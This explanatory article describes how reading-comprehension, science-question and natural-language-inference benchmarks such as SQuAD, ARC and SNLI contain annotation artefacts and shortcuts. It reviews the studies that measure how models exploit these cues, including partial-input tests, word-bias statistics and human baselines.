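# Shortcuts in reading-comprehension and science-question benchmarks

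## Reading and science tests and how they are scored

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. Researchers run a system on the items, count how many it gets right, and compare the result with the scores of other systems and sometimes of people. Reading-comprehension benchmarks consist of questions about a passage, and science benchmarks consist of questions like those in a school exam. A high score does not always mean that the system can read or knows some science, although people tend to draw that conclusion. Test items often contain surface cues that happen to point to the right answer, and a system trained on thousands of similar items can learn those cues and little else.

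Much of the evidence on this problem concerns the datasets SQuAD (Stanford Question Answering Dataset), which tests reading, and ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge), which tests school science. ARC comes from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) and is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

### One item from each test

A SQuAD item is a paragraph from Wikipedia plus a question. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses one from the article on Super Bowl 50. The paragraph reports that Peyton Manning, at 39, became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and that the earlier record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The system receives the paragraph and the question and must answer with a stretch of words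 copied from the paragraph, choosing where it starts and stops. This format is called extractive question answering. A program then scores the answer by comparing it with the reference answer, "John Elway".

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, hired online crowdworkers to write questions for machines to answer. Each worker saw one paragraph at a time, had about four minutes for it, wrote up to five questions and highlighted the answer to each. Workers could therefore see the answer as they wrote each question. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. The workers produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles. Systems learn from the questions on 80% of the articles. The rest are divided between a development set and a final test set, which the researchers did not publish.

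An ARC item is a multiple-choice science question with no passage. One of them reads "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" and offers four options: speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. The system receives the question and options, and earns a point for choosing "pressure". It may use any text to find the answer.

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 questions that examiners had written for pupils in grades 3 to 9, roughly ages 8 to 13. The questions came from about twenty sources, most of them American state exams, though a single anonymous provider supplied about two thirds of the questions. Examiners want to separate pupils who have learned the material from those who have not, and have no reason to check whether a search engine could pick out the right answer. Clark and colleagues point out that simple programs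 can solve large portions of such exams for this reason, so they divided their dataset, ARC, into an easy part and a harder one.

### Exact match and F1

On ARC, a system earns one point for a correct choice, or 1/*k* of a point if it reports a tie between *k* options that include the correct one. Its overall score is the average over all questions, as a percentage.

Extractive answers need more care, because two people can agree on an answer and still highlight different words. SQuAD therefore has two scores. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is all or nothing: the system's answer has to be the same string as one of the reference answers. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. It rests on two fractions. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the system returned.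 F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "John Elway" and the system returns "quarterback John Elway", the strings differ, so exact match is 0. Two of the system's three words occur in the reference, so precision is 2/3. The system found both reference words, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. When a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the test score is the average over all questions.

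F1 ignores word order and meaning. If the correct answer is "John Elway", "Elway John" would earn a full 1, and "John Smith" would earn 0.5 although it names the wrong man. An average F1 of 80% over a hundred questions can come from 80 perfect answers and 20 that score zero, or from a hundred answers that each contain one extra word. Exact match would be 80% in the first case and 0% in the second, so most papers on SQuAD report both scores.

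### Chance and the human baseline

The lower reference point for judging a score is the chance level, the score expected from random guessing. For ARC it is 25.02% rather than 25%, because a few questions have three or five options instead of four. A guesser's score also varies with luck. On the 1,172 test questions in the harder part of ARC, Clark and colleagues put the 95% margin at 2.5 points either way, so a score of 27% could be due to guessing.

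Random guessing on SQuAD gets only 1.3% exact match and 4.3% F1, but those figures are for a guesser who ignores the question. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* that extraction is in effect multiple choice with about a hundred options, and far fewer for a system that can tell which phrases are likely answers. For example, the Super Bowl paragraph names two people, so a system that has learned only that the answer to a question about a quarterback is a person's name has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

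The upper reference point is usually a human baseline, the score people get on the same items. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers to every development and test question from other crowdworkers, who earned $9 an hour at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes. To calculate the human score, they compared the second answer to each question with the remaining ones. This gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the first release. For version 1.1, which became standard, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the usual figures of 82.304% and 91.221%.

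This procedure measures how often one hurried worker highlights the same words as another. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others "Scottish Parliament building". The first person lost the point because the question was vague. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that the method probably understates what people can do.

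Reported human scores on SQuAD vary between studies. *NewsQA* (2016), the paper behind a rival dataset built on news articles, reports a human F1 of only 80.7% on SQuAD, compared with the SQuAD team's own figure of 90.5% at the time. Jia and Liang had three people answer each question in a sample, took the majority answer, and got 92.6%. Most of this twelve-point spread probably reflects how the researchers asked and scored the questions rather than how well people read. Clark and colleagues reported no human score for ARC.

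### Shortcuts, artefacts and partial inputs

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on most test items without the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a paragraph about a lighthouse contains a single date, 1884, and the question is "When did the lighthouse open?" The rule "if the question begins with *when*, return the date" gives the right answer without any understanding of what a lighthouse is or what it means for one to open. If the paragraph also said that the lighthouse closed in 1971, the rule could not choose between the two dates. An ordinary test will not expose such a rule, because its items come from the same source as the training items and share their patterns. Jia and Liang write that a system can do well by relying on superficial cues if they "happen to be predictive most of the time".

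An annotation artefact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the answer and results from how the items were written or selected. Suppose an examiner words the correct options carefully and writes the wrong ones quickly, and the longest option is correct in 55 of 100 four-option questions. This artefact is in the data whether or not any system uses it. Always choosing the longest option is a shortcut that exploits the artefact, and it scores 55%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

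In a partial-input test, researchers remove part of each item and have the system answer anyway. With the same 100 questions, they could delete the question text and leave only the options. If the options held no clue, the system's score should fall to about 25%. If it scores 55%, something in the options gives the answer away. The test can show that a cue is available, but it is harder to establish whether a system relies on that cue when it sees the complete item, because the system might also know the science.

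Several key experiments on artefacts used a related task, natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A man is playing the cello in the street" implies "A man is outdoors" and contradicts "The street is empty". *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) credits NLI research with establishing that artefacts can let a system predict the answer from only part of an item.

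### The human score on SQuAD, January 2018

The question of what a SQuAD score means reached the newspapers in January 2018, when systems from two companies passed the human score on Stanford's public ranking within days of each other. Every entry had stayed below that score for the previous year and a half. According to Microsoft's announcement, quoted in Durusau (2018), *For Some Definition of “Read” and “Answer”*, Microsoft submitted its system on 3 January and scored an exact match of 82.650%, and Alibaba submitted its system on 5 January and scored 82.440%. The human score was 82.304%. The best systems now score close to the ceiling on both SQuAD and ARC.

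Microsoft called this a "human parity milestone" and looked ahead to software that would help doctors and lawyers get through long documents. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, went further and hailed the moment "where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alizila, the company's news site. Fortune ran Bloomberg's story as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

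SQuAD's test set has roughly ten thousand questions, so Alibaba's lead was about 14 questions and Microsoft's about 35. Both leads are smaller than the sampling error for a test of that size, which is about three quarters of a point either way. Both were also on exact match only. A tweet celebrating the result, reproduced by GeekWire (2018), described F1 as the next challenge.

Some critics questioned the human baseline. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told reporters that the SQuAD team had collected human answers to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure human ability. Full Fact calculated that the workers had 24 seconds for each answer and were paid about six cents for it. This objection was sound, but it mattered most while system and human scores were close. By 2023, the best systems scored 8.3 points above the human baseline on exact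 match, according to Declerck and colleagues. Part of that lead may come from systems learning chance regularities shared by the training and test items, which a person who has never seen the training items cannot do.

Others objected to the task. In an article that Valley News carried, Stephen Merity of the software company Salesforce called the result an "amazing achievement" but said that calling it superhuman was "madness". Every paragraph was guaranteed to contain the answer, so a system always returned an answer and could not signal that the text was insufficient. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, added questions that the text did not answer. Percy Liang, who helped create SQuAD, said that elementary school reading exercises were harder because they ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise.

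Liang also described a shortcut in an article from The Verge that downes.ca reproduces. A system asked when someone was born, he explained, "will just spot the 'when' in the question" and look for dates in the passage. His colleague Pranav Rajpurkar agreed that many of the models relied on pattern matching, but he thought the progress was real. Before SQuAD, he said, nobody could have stated with confidence that computers would match people even on factual questions about Wikipedia. In an article carried by Valley News, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the institute behind ARC, called the systems "brittle" and said that small changes to a paragraph led to very bad behaviour. A better human baseline or slightly higher leaderboard scores could not have settled whether he and Liang were right, because a system can raise its exact match and F1 scores by using a reliable cue as well as by understanding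 the passage.

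## How the writing of questions leaves cues in a dataset

Most of these cues come from the people who write the questions. Crowdworkers write quickly, often with the source text in front of them, and they imitate the examples in their instructions. Each question may be good on its own, but thousands of them share patterns that a system can learn.

### Borrowed words and stock phrases

SQuAD's instructions asked question writers to use their own words, but the writers had just read the paragraph. According to *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025), 53% of the words in an average SQuAD question also occur in the passage, compared with 46% for OneStopQA, a reading test with passages and questions similar in length to SQuAD's. For content words alone, which exclude words like "the" and "of", the figures are 49% and 38%.

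Shared words help a system most when they are close to the answer. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google dataset whose question writers never saw the answers. Each writer read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they didn't answer. Someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. Other workers then looked for the answer. In English, these questions share an average of 0.38 words with the 200 characters around the answer, compared with 1.52 for a set of questions from SQuAD. The Google questions are shorter, at about seven words compared with ten, but that explains only a small part of the fourfold difference. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021) reports that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, does worse on SQuAD questions that share fewer words with the passage.

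The examples in the instructions also influence the questions that workers write. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the instructions for 14 datasets with the questions collected. On average, 73% of a dataset's example questions followed a single pattern, and so did about 61% of the collected ones. For Quoref, which tests whether a system can work out who or what a pronoun refers to, about 36% of the examples began with some version of "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the workers' questions. When workers wrote questions for two of the datasets from instructions without examples, the usual pattern was much rarer, which suggests that the task alone does not explain it.

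A repeated opening narrows what a system has to learn, even though it does not give away the answer. DROP requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, and many of its questions begin with phrases like "How many yards". When Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on questions of this kind, it reached an F1 of 75.7% on similar test questions and 31.8% on the rest. In the same experiment on a set of science questions, the gap was only one point, so the effect depends heavily on the dataset. It also depends on the model. On the six datasets where they compared two model sizes, the larger model's score dropped about half as much.

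Individual writers have their own habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions in which the same worker wrote each question and its wrong options. The 5,457 questions came from 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24% of them, and BERT identified that worker's questions with an F1 of 0.8. When tested on questions from groups of five workers whose writing it had not seen in training, BERT was 12 to 23 points less accurate than on a random sample of the same size.

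Geva and colleagues tested whether those workers had simply written harder questions. For each of the five most productive workers, they moved 10% to 30% of the worker's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which would be surprising if the questions were just harder. In a much larger dataset, written by 380 people, the same change made little difference.

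### Answering without the premise

In 2018, two groups working on natural language inference showed how much such habits can reveal about the answer. Their main example was SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers had read the caption of a photograph, which served as the premise, and written three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction).

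Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, deleted the premises and trained a program called fastText on the hypotheses alone. It classifies a text by its words and word pairs, using no grammar and hardly any word order. fastText scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that adds fiction, letters and telephone conversations, it scored 53.9%, compared with a baseline of 35.4%.

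In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same experiment with a neural network on ten datasets. The network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The table gives seven of the ten results.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
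| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| FN+ | A program swapped in paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

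The relative gains are largest for the two datasets that crowdworkers wrote. Two datasets are limited evidence, but the words that predicted the labels also suggest that the cues came from the writers. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses were in contradictions, as were 88% of the uses of "sleeping". If a caption describes people doing something, the quickest way to contradict it is to write that nobody is there or that they are asleep. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

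To write entailed hypotheses, workers replaced a specific word in the caption with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added something the caption could not confirm, such as that a man was tall or sad, or a reason beginning with "because". Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field. Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Poliak and colleagues point out that the procedure did not reward workers for finding less obvious examples.

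Programs can leave artefacts too. The program that generated FN+ replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and some replacements produced nonsense like "That is the way the system creations". Bad grammar therefore became a sign that the premise did not imply the hypothesis. Ordinary knowledge explains the high score on SPR, where many hypotheses resemble "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. A high score in a partial-input test means that the missing part was often unnecessary, which can result from either an artefact or ordinary knowledge.

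Gururangan and colleagues examined whether systems that see both sentences still use the cues. They divided the SNLI test set into easy items, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it had got wrong. The best of the three systems they tested scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts. The 21-point gap supports that conclusion, although hard items may be hard for other reasons too. But the system must also have used something else, presumably the premise, because fastText's cues alone would have given the wrong label for every hard item. Researchers still run this check with newer models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, uses a hypothesis-only classifier built on the pretrained language model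 ELECTRA.

### A statistical test for single words

"Nobody" is an obvious give-away, but most words are only weakly associated with one label, and it is unclear how strong an association should count as a fault. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict rule that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. If there are *k* possible labels, each should occur in 1/*k* of the items that contain the word.

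One argument for removing correlations between single words and labels uses the example of "amazing". A film review that contains the word is probably favourable, and a company that only wants to sort reviews would be right to use that correlation. But a competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and looks at how it combines with the rest of the text. A researcher who wants to know whether a system can do the same has to remove the correlation, because otherwise the system can get the right answer from the word alone.

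Real datasets do not meet this standard, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of a biased writer to explain why. Suppose there are two labels, positive and negative, and the writer draws items from an ideal dataset in which "amazing" is equally common with both. If a negative item contains "amazing", the writer rejects it with probability *r* and draws another. Among the accepted items that contain the word, the positive share is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is one half when there is no bias (*r* = 0) and two thirds when the writer rejects half of the negative items with "amazing" (*r* = 1/2).

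The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more items from the same writers does not change the bias and only makes it easier to detect. Adding writers helps if their habits differ enough to cancel out, which is less likely if they have all read the same instructions.

To find biased words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

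Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a word appears in 400 options of a four-option science test and 160 of them are correct. Then p̂ is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.25. The denominator is √(0.25 × 0.75/400), or about 0.0217, so z is 0.15/0.0217, or about 6.9. This means that options containing the word are correct at a rate almost seven standard errors above chance.

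If the word appeared in only 40 options and 16 were correct, the share would still be 40%, but z would be about 2.2. In a vocabulary of thousands of words, many will reach that value by chance. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set a threshold that keeps the risk of any false alarm to about 1%, which corresponds to a z of about 5. The expected share for each label is 33.3%. To count as biased, a word that occurs 100 times has to appear with one label in about 57% of cases, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

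Very many words in SNLI exceed the threshold, including "to" and "for", which lean towards neutral. Gardner and colleagues tested whether a trained system picks up such slight tendencies. They used ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after it had been fine-tuned (trained further on one task) on SNLI, and gave it single words in place of sentence pairs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z for that label with the 50 lowest. ALBERT assigned the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

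They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a system may treat the same word differently inside a sentence. A high z also shows only how certain one can be that a cue exists, not how useful it is. A word that goes with its label 36% of the time is almost useless by itself, although a classifier can add up several weak cues in the same sentence.

### The case against balancing

Researchers who consider every correlation between a word and a label a fault can balance the dataset, adding or removing items until each word occurs equally often with each label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this would leave some shortcuts in place and remove things a system ought to learn.

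They illustrate the first problem with a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. Yet a system that memorised the four pairs could still call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, then triples and longer combinations. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing in the dataset for a system to learn.

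Balancing a dataset to remove correlations is also a problem because many correlations reflect the world. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and someone who asks who the president of the United States is, without giving a year, usually means the current one. Readers need such default assumptions because texts leave most of their context unstated. A training set with equal numbers of happy and unhappy gift recipients would give a model no evidence that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

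Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, also thinks that the rule goes too far, because words can correlate with labels even when no writer is biased. In his simplified model of restaurant reviews, single words are uninformative only if negated statements are exactly as common as plain ones in both favourable and unfavourable reviews, which is almost never true of real text. He would target a narrower set of correlations. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a favourable review. But changing "pizza" to "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the verdict the same, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is the one to remove, since it may not hold among other reviewers. A z-test cannot distinguish the two words, so someone who knows the task has to.

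Words that Gururangan and colleagues listed as give-aways can still be necessary for a correct answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". A system needs both the word "not" and the premise to tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. When they removed features of this kind from a system's internal representation, its performance fell significantly.

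These objections weaken Gardner and colleagues' argument less for test sets than for training sets. Schwartz and Stanovsky worry mainly about what a system can learn from balanced data. A designer could leave the correlations in the training data and still write test items on which relying on stock phrases does not help. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend large test sets instead of large training sets, and accept that balancing removes some harmful cues. Science tests are a harder case, because the association between "barometer" and "pressure" is both a correlation between two words and the fact that the examiner wants pupils to know.

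### Why training picks cues up

A system trained on data that contains a cue could still learn to read, which would also give the right answers. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated why systems often use the cue instead. They made two versions of thousands of SQuAD items, one that could be solved with a shortcut and one that required recognising a paraphrase.

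Their first dataset concerns the shortcut of returning the only date, person or place in the passage. They took questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where" and reworded them by machine translation into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They discarded any question that still shared more than a quarter of its content words with the sentence containing the answer. One of the remaining questions is "When did Luther graduate?" In the challenging version, the passage reports that Luther entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so a system has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentence with 1501, leaving 1506 as the only date. The dataset contains 7,072 pairs of challenging and shortcut versions.

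The second dataset, with 8,514 pairs, is about word matching. The challenging passage contains only a paraphrase of the answer sentence, while the shortcut passage also contains the original, which has at least 75% of the question's content words. Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions from the two datasets by hand and found 76 answerable. Of the 36 answerable challenging questions, six did not require the paraphrase, so the datasets separate challenging questions from shortcut questions well but not perfectly.

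They then trained BERT and an older reading system, BiDAF, on mixtures in which the share of shortcut questions ranged from 0% to 90%. BiDAF's F1 on the first dataset's challenging questions fell from 69% with no shortcut questions in training to 55% with 90%. Both systems got worse on challenging questions in both datasets as the share rose, while their scores on shortcut questions changed much less. Average scores fell gradually, with no abrupt drop at a particular share. BiDAF began to fail on the Luther question when shortcut questions made up more than 70% of the training set, but that is a single example.

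Each added shortcut question replaced a challenging one. When shortcut questions made up 90% of the first dataset's training set, only about 630 challenging questions were left, down from 6,306. BiDAF's performance may have dropped partly because it trained on fewer paraphrases, and not only because the shortcut interfered with learning.

Lai and colleagues' other experiments show more directly that the shortcut is easier to learn. BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps when all of them were shortcut questions, and after about 350 when all were challenging. BERT also needed less capacity for the shortcut questions. With part of its last layer switched off, it reached an F1 of 91% on them using 96 of the layer's 768 units, but needed 384 units to do the same on the challenging ones.

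This difference matters because training adjusts the system's parameters after each small batch of questions in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and early on that direction favours the shortcut. With 90% shortcut questions in training, BiDAF's score on them climbed quickly over the first 300 steps and then stayed at about 85%, while its score on the challenging questions hardly moved for the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that too few questions were still producing errors to push the system towards a better method. With only 10% shortcut questions, BiDAF still learned the shortcut first, and the gap between its scores on the two kinds of question reached 27 points. But most of its training questions were still producing errors then, and as training went on, its score on the challenging questions rose above 60% and the gap narrowed to 24 points.

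## Answering reading questions by matching words, or with part of the text removed

Lai and colleagues edited SQuAD passages so that a simple rule would find the answer. Many passages need no editing, because a rule that combines answer type with word matching already works on them.

### Answer type plus nearby words

One SQuAD question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and later lists examples: Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A careful reader connects the two sentences. The rule needs only three steps:

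1. The question begins with "when", so the answer is a time.
2. The passage contains three candidates: 1677–1683, 1677–1696 and 1688–1692.
3. The words "St. Kazimierz Church" occur in the question and stand directly before the third candidate, so the answer is 1688–1692.

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, built two systems around this rule. The first, which follows the rule closely, considers every stretch of up to ten words and adds two scores, one for how well the stretch fits the expected answer type and one for how many question words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. It reached an F1 of 56.2% on SQuAD's development set, compared with 51.0% for the SQuAD team's baseline.

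The second system, FastQA, is a recurrent neural network, which reads the passage word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary. Its input also marks every passage word that occurs in the question. A version without these marks had an F1 of 58.2%, and adding a yes-or-no mark raised it to 71.8%. With a second mark that gives more weight to rare words, and some refinements, FastQA reached 77.1% on the test set, compared with 77.9% for the best single system on the public ranking at the end of December 2016. FastQA achieved this without the component that most researchers were then working on, which compares every question word with every passage word.

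FastQA could have learned more than the rule that inspired it, so Weissenborn and colleagues checked some of its answers by hand. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and directly explained 35 of 55 errors. For example, when asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, FastQA returned the date of the record high, which the passage mentions first. These counts show that FastQA's answers usually agree with the rule, but not that FastQA applies it. The first system, which is much closer to the bare rule, scored about 20 points lower, so word order must have helped FastQA.

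Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, arrived at the same rule by studying six systems built by others. All six gave an exactly correct answer to 5,874 of the 10,570 development questions. The features that helped distinguish these questions from the rest were the number of question words near the answer and whether the answer was a name, date or number with few competing candidates in the passage. How hard the passage was for a person to read made almost no difference. Given a question that all six systems got right and one that at least one system missed, these features pick out the first 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is moderate, and Rondeau and Hazen doubt that the systems literally carry out the rule's steps.

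The most telling example is a question about when Roman numerals would return to the Super Bowl's name. The right answer is "Super Bowl LI", but all six systems answered "June 4, 2014", the only date in the passage and the day the league announced that it would suspend the numerals.

BERT, which came later and scored much higher, made similar mistakes. *Bend but Don't Break?* (Pugaliya, Route and colleagues, 2019) examined 100 of BERT's completely wrong answers on SQuAD. In 34%, BERT chose the wrong phrase of the right type, and in 22% it took a phrase from an irrelevant sentence that shared words with the question. These mistakes are weaker evidence than the Super Bowl answer because a hurried person might make them too.

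### How much of other datasets is easy

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) turned each half of the rule into a test and ran both on twelve datasets. For the answer type, they gave a system only the first few words of the question. For word matching, they checked whether the answer was in the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question. They called a question hard if the system scored zero using only the question's first two words and the answer was not in the most similar sentence, and easy otherwise.

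The table shows the share of easy questions in eight of the datasets, along with the system's scores on all questions and on the hard ones. The scores are F1 for the first four datasets, a similar measure of word overlap for NarrativeQA, and accuracy for the last three.

| Dataset | Material | Easy questions | Score, all | Score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia paragraphs | 84.3% | 77.2% | 45.2% |
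| NewsQA | News articles | 70.0% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, Wikipedia | 40.2% | 49.3% | 32.5% |
| QAngaroo | Facts linked across Wikipedia articles | 63.1% | 49.3% | 2.6% |
| NarrativeQA | Story summaries | 71.8% | 43.7% | 39.6% |
| MCScript | Stories about everyday activities | 72.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% |
| RACE | English exams | 41.2% | 42.7% | 23.5% |
| MCTest | Short stories | 37.6% | 34.3% | 4.3% |

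The 84.3% of SQuAD questions classed as easy are those whose answer is somewhere in the sentence most similar to the question. The system may still have to find the answer within that sentence, so picking the sentence does not necessarily solve the question. A stricter count is the share of questions on which the system reached an F1 of at least 50% when the question was cut to its first two words. That was 22.4% for SQuAD, 29.7% for NewsQA and 49.8% for QAngaroo. QAngaroo's questions are database entries such as "country of citizenship" followed by a name, and the system reached almost its full score from the first item, without the name.

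Scores on hard questions are also low partly because of how Sugawara and colleagues selected those questions. A hard question is one that the system got wrong when given only two words of the question. If the system tends to give the same answer whatever the rest of the question is, it will get that question wrong again. This probably explains why the score on hard MCTest questions was 4.3%, far below the chance level of 25%.

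They read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, which gave better evidence that the two groups differ. Among the valid SQuAD questions in the sample, word matching was enough to answer 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones. Outside knowledge was required for 23% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones.

### Learning where the answer usually is

About a third of the questions in SQuAD's training set have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on only those 28,263 questions, and it reached an F1 of 37.5% on the ordinary development set. BERT trained on the same number of randomly drawn questions reached 85.1%. The model trained only on first-sentence answers scored 85.8% on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 12.1% on the rest.

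A system can easily pick up this cue because its output is a position. Most extractive systems assign each word in the passage a probability of starting or ending the answer. If every training answer is near the beginning, the system can reduce its errors by favouring early words before it has learned anything about the question. Cutting the training passages to their first sentence raised F1 to 81.2%, since the answer could then be anywhere in BERT's training text.

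Ko and colleagues also found a way to train on the biased questions without teaching the bias. During training, they combined BERT's probability *p* for each word with a position score *b*:

adjusted probability ∝ *p* × exp(*g* × *b*)

Here *b* is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others, and *g* sets the strength of the adjustment. Because the formula already favours the first sentence, BERT gains little by learning to do so itself. For the test, they removed the adjustment and used *p* alone. With *g* fixed at 1, the adjustment favoured words in the first sentence by only about 2.7 to 1, and F1 rose to just 42.2%. When the system could set *g* for each question, *g* averaged 7.42, which favoured those words by roughly 1,700 to 1, and F1 rose to 81.6%.

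BERT did not develop the position bias when trained on the full SQuAD training set. It scored 88.7% when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6% when it was elsewhere. Such systems can therefore learn to rely on position from badly skewed data, but this shortcut does not explain their high scores on SQuAD.

Some recent datasets are still skewed in this way. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines datasets in which a system must find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. In some, the labelled step is almost always where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right.

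### Removing the question or the passage

A reading-comprehension test should require both the passage and the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked this on five datasets, whose creators had often not reported passage-only or question-only scores. To remove the information in the question, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. To remove the information in the passage, they replaced it with gibberish that contained the possible answers in random places.

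Two of the datasets they tested are SQuAD and bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks that a program generates from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. The other three are fill-in-the-blank tests:

- The Children's Book Test (CBT) gives 20 sentences from a book and removes a word from the 21st. The system chooses among ten words of the same kind, such as ten verbs.
- CNN gives a news article and removes a name from a one-sentence highlight. Code labels replace all the names, so that a system cannot use what it knows about a person or place.
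- Who-did-What gives a news article and removes a person's name from the first sentence of another article about the same events. There are 3.5 candidates on average, and the names are real.

| Dataset | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| CBT, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| CBT, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| CBT, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
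| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

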